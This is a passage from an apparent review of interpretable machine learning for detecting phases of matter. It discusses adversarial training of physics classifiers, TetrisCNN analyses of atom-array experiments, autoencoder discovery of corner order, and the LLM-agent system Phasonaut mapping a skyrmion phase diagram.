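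One remedy is adversarial training, in which the network also trains on altered examples with their correct labels. For the topological insulator, this raised the accuracy on altered examples from about 60% to 98%. In the Ising network, it made the contributions of the 900 positions more equal, reducing their standard deviation from 0.88 to 0.20. The estimated critical temperature also improved from 2.255 to 2.268 (the exact value is 2.269). The network thus came closer to computing the magnetization. Jiang and colleagues warn, however, that adversarial training may not protect against attacks prepared on a different network.

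Another remedy is to build the symmetry into the network. A network that averages over all patches, like Wetzel and Scherzer's, cannot give one position more weight than another. The argument that simulations almost never produce the worst inputs defends a classifier's accuracy, but not the claim that it encodes a particular observable. The same is true of the worst gauge copies. The argument is also weaker for experiments, where noise can act like an adversarial change, as *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* points out.

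### Have these methods found new observables?

The same paper, from September 2026, tests TetrisCNN on measurements of atoms held in place by laser light. Each atom can be in one of two states, so it acts as a spin. In one experiment, an 8 × 8 array starts with all spins down. As the researchers change the laser over several microseconds, the spins leave this state and later form an antiferromagnetic pattern.

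The team first used five established methods, including learning by confusion, to find the main change without labels. The methods agreed best on a time of 1.1 microseconds. TetrisCNN then learned to distinguish snapshots taken before this time from those taken after it, with 99% accuracy. Only the branch for single spins stayed active, so the classifier is a threshold on the ordinary magnetization. The formula showed that the five methods had detected the gradual loss of the initial all-down state, not the antiferromagnetic transition. Calculations for similar arrays place that transition at about 2.6 to 3.2 microseconds. TetrisCNN could not have returned the antiferromagnetic order parameter, because its averages over all positions treat the two sublattices alike.

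In a second experiment, on an XY magnet, TetrisCNN used the magnetization along X and two averages measured along Z, the product of neighbouring spins and the product of diagonally adjacent spins. A quadratic formula in these three quantities reproduced 99.8% of the network's decisions. The formula contains the square of the X magnetization, which is closely related to the known order parameter. But a network trained only on X measurements reached 70% accuracy, compared with 91% for one trained only on Z measurements. The known order parameter was therefore less useful for classifying single snapshots than the two spin products, which physicists do not normally regard as order parameters. All three quantities were familiar, and the network could choose only among patterns that fit into a 2 × 2 square.

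Many different combinations of TetrisCNN's branches were also almost equally accurate, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The penalty on large filters selects a simple combination, so the resulting formula correctly describes the trained network but is not the only good description of the phases.

A network's success can also lead physicists to new observables indirectly. For example, classifiers trained on the Ising model also work on Potts models. To explain this, *Discovering novel order parameters in the Potts model* (2025) examines the fractions of spins in the less common states instead of the fraction in the most common one. These fractions also give the correct critical temperatures and exponents for the three- and four-state models. Physicists rather than the network constructed these new order parameters, which describe the same ordering as the usual one.

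de Schoulepnikoff, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning*, come closer to an automated discovery. They trained an autoencoder on unlabelled snapshots of another atom array and plotted its compressed description against the experimental settings. An unexpected region appeared inside a phase in which the edges of the array are ordered. The autoencoder's predicted probabilities showed that in this region only the corners were ordered, which nobody had reported before.

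They then searched for a formula that separates this region from the edge-ordered phase. Because the corners had proved important, they allowed only products of two of the four corner atoms. The result was x₁x₄ + 2x₂x₃, where atoms 1 and 4 are at opposite corners, as are atoms 2 and 3. This formula was also positive in two other phases, so they subtracted a correlation between neighbouring atoms to exclude those phases. The corner order was new, but their choice of terms largely determined its formula. The search fitted the labels of the two regions, not the autoencoder's gradients, so the formula describes the snapshots but may not describe what the autoencoder computes.

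Corner order depends on the array having corners, so it may not count as a phase of a large system. In a second model, a chain of quantum spins, de Schoulepnikoff and colleagues found another unexpected region and a formula for it, but the signal weakened as they increased the length from 15 to 75 spins. They suggest the region may be an effect of the chain's finite size.

Zhou and colleagues used an autoencoder to automate the search for phases in a model of a Chern insulator with 50 adjustable parameters. With 300,000 ground-state calculations per run, the search reached phases with a median of 207 different Chern numbers, compared with 139 for random sampling. The researchers calculated the Chern numbers separately to count the phases. As in the gauge theory, the search itself returned no observable.

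Language models can supply the observables. *Fully Automated Discovery of Phase Diagrams Using Agentic Large Language Models* (Amelung, Nägele and Marquardt, 2026) describes Phasonaut, a system of two agents that request simulations, write code to calculate order parameters and draw the phase boundaries, all without knowing the Hamiltonian. The order parameters are explicit code, so there is no hidden function to interpret.

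Amelung and colleagues ran Phasonaut on a magnet that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied in this form. Using 241 simulations, it proposed a phase diagram with three phases: one aligned with the external field, one with spiral order, and one with a regular array of small magnetic whirls called skyrmions. Separate numerical checks made this diagram plausible. The phase diagram was new, but the agents identified its phases with standard quantities such as the magnetization, the chirality and the Fourier spectrum of the spins. The agents' instructions listed common phases and order parameters, and the agents could also draw on the physics in the language model's training data.

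The agents were less reliable when the order was non-local. In tests on eight models with known phase diagrams, they usually identified the conventional magnetic phases, but they recognised the topological phase of a quantum spin chain in only two of five runs. They also tended to keep their first hypothesis when new data contradicted it.
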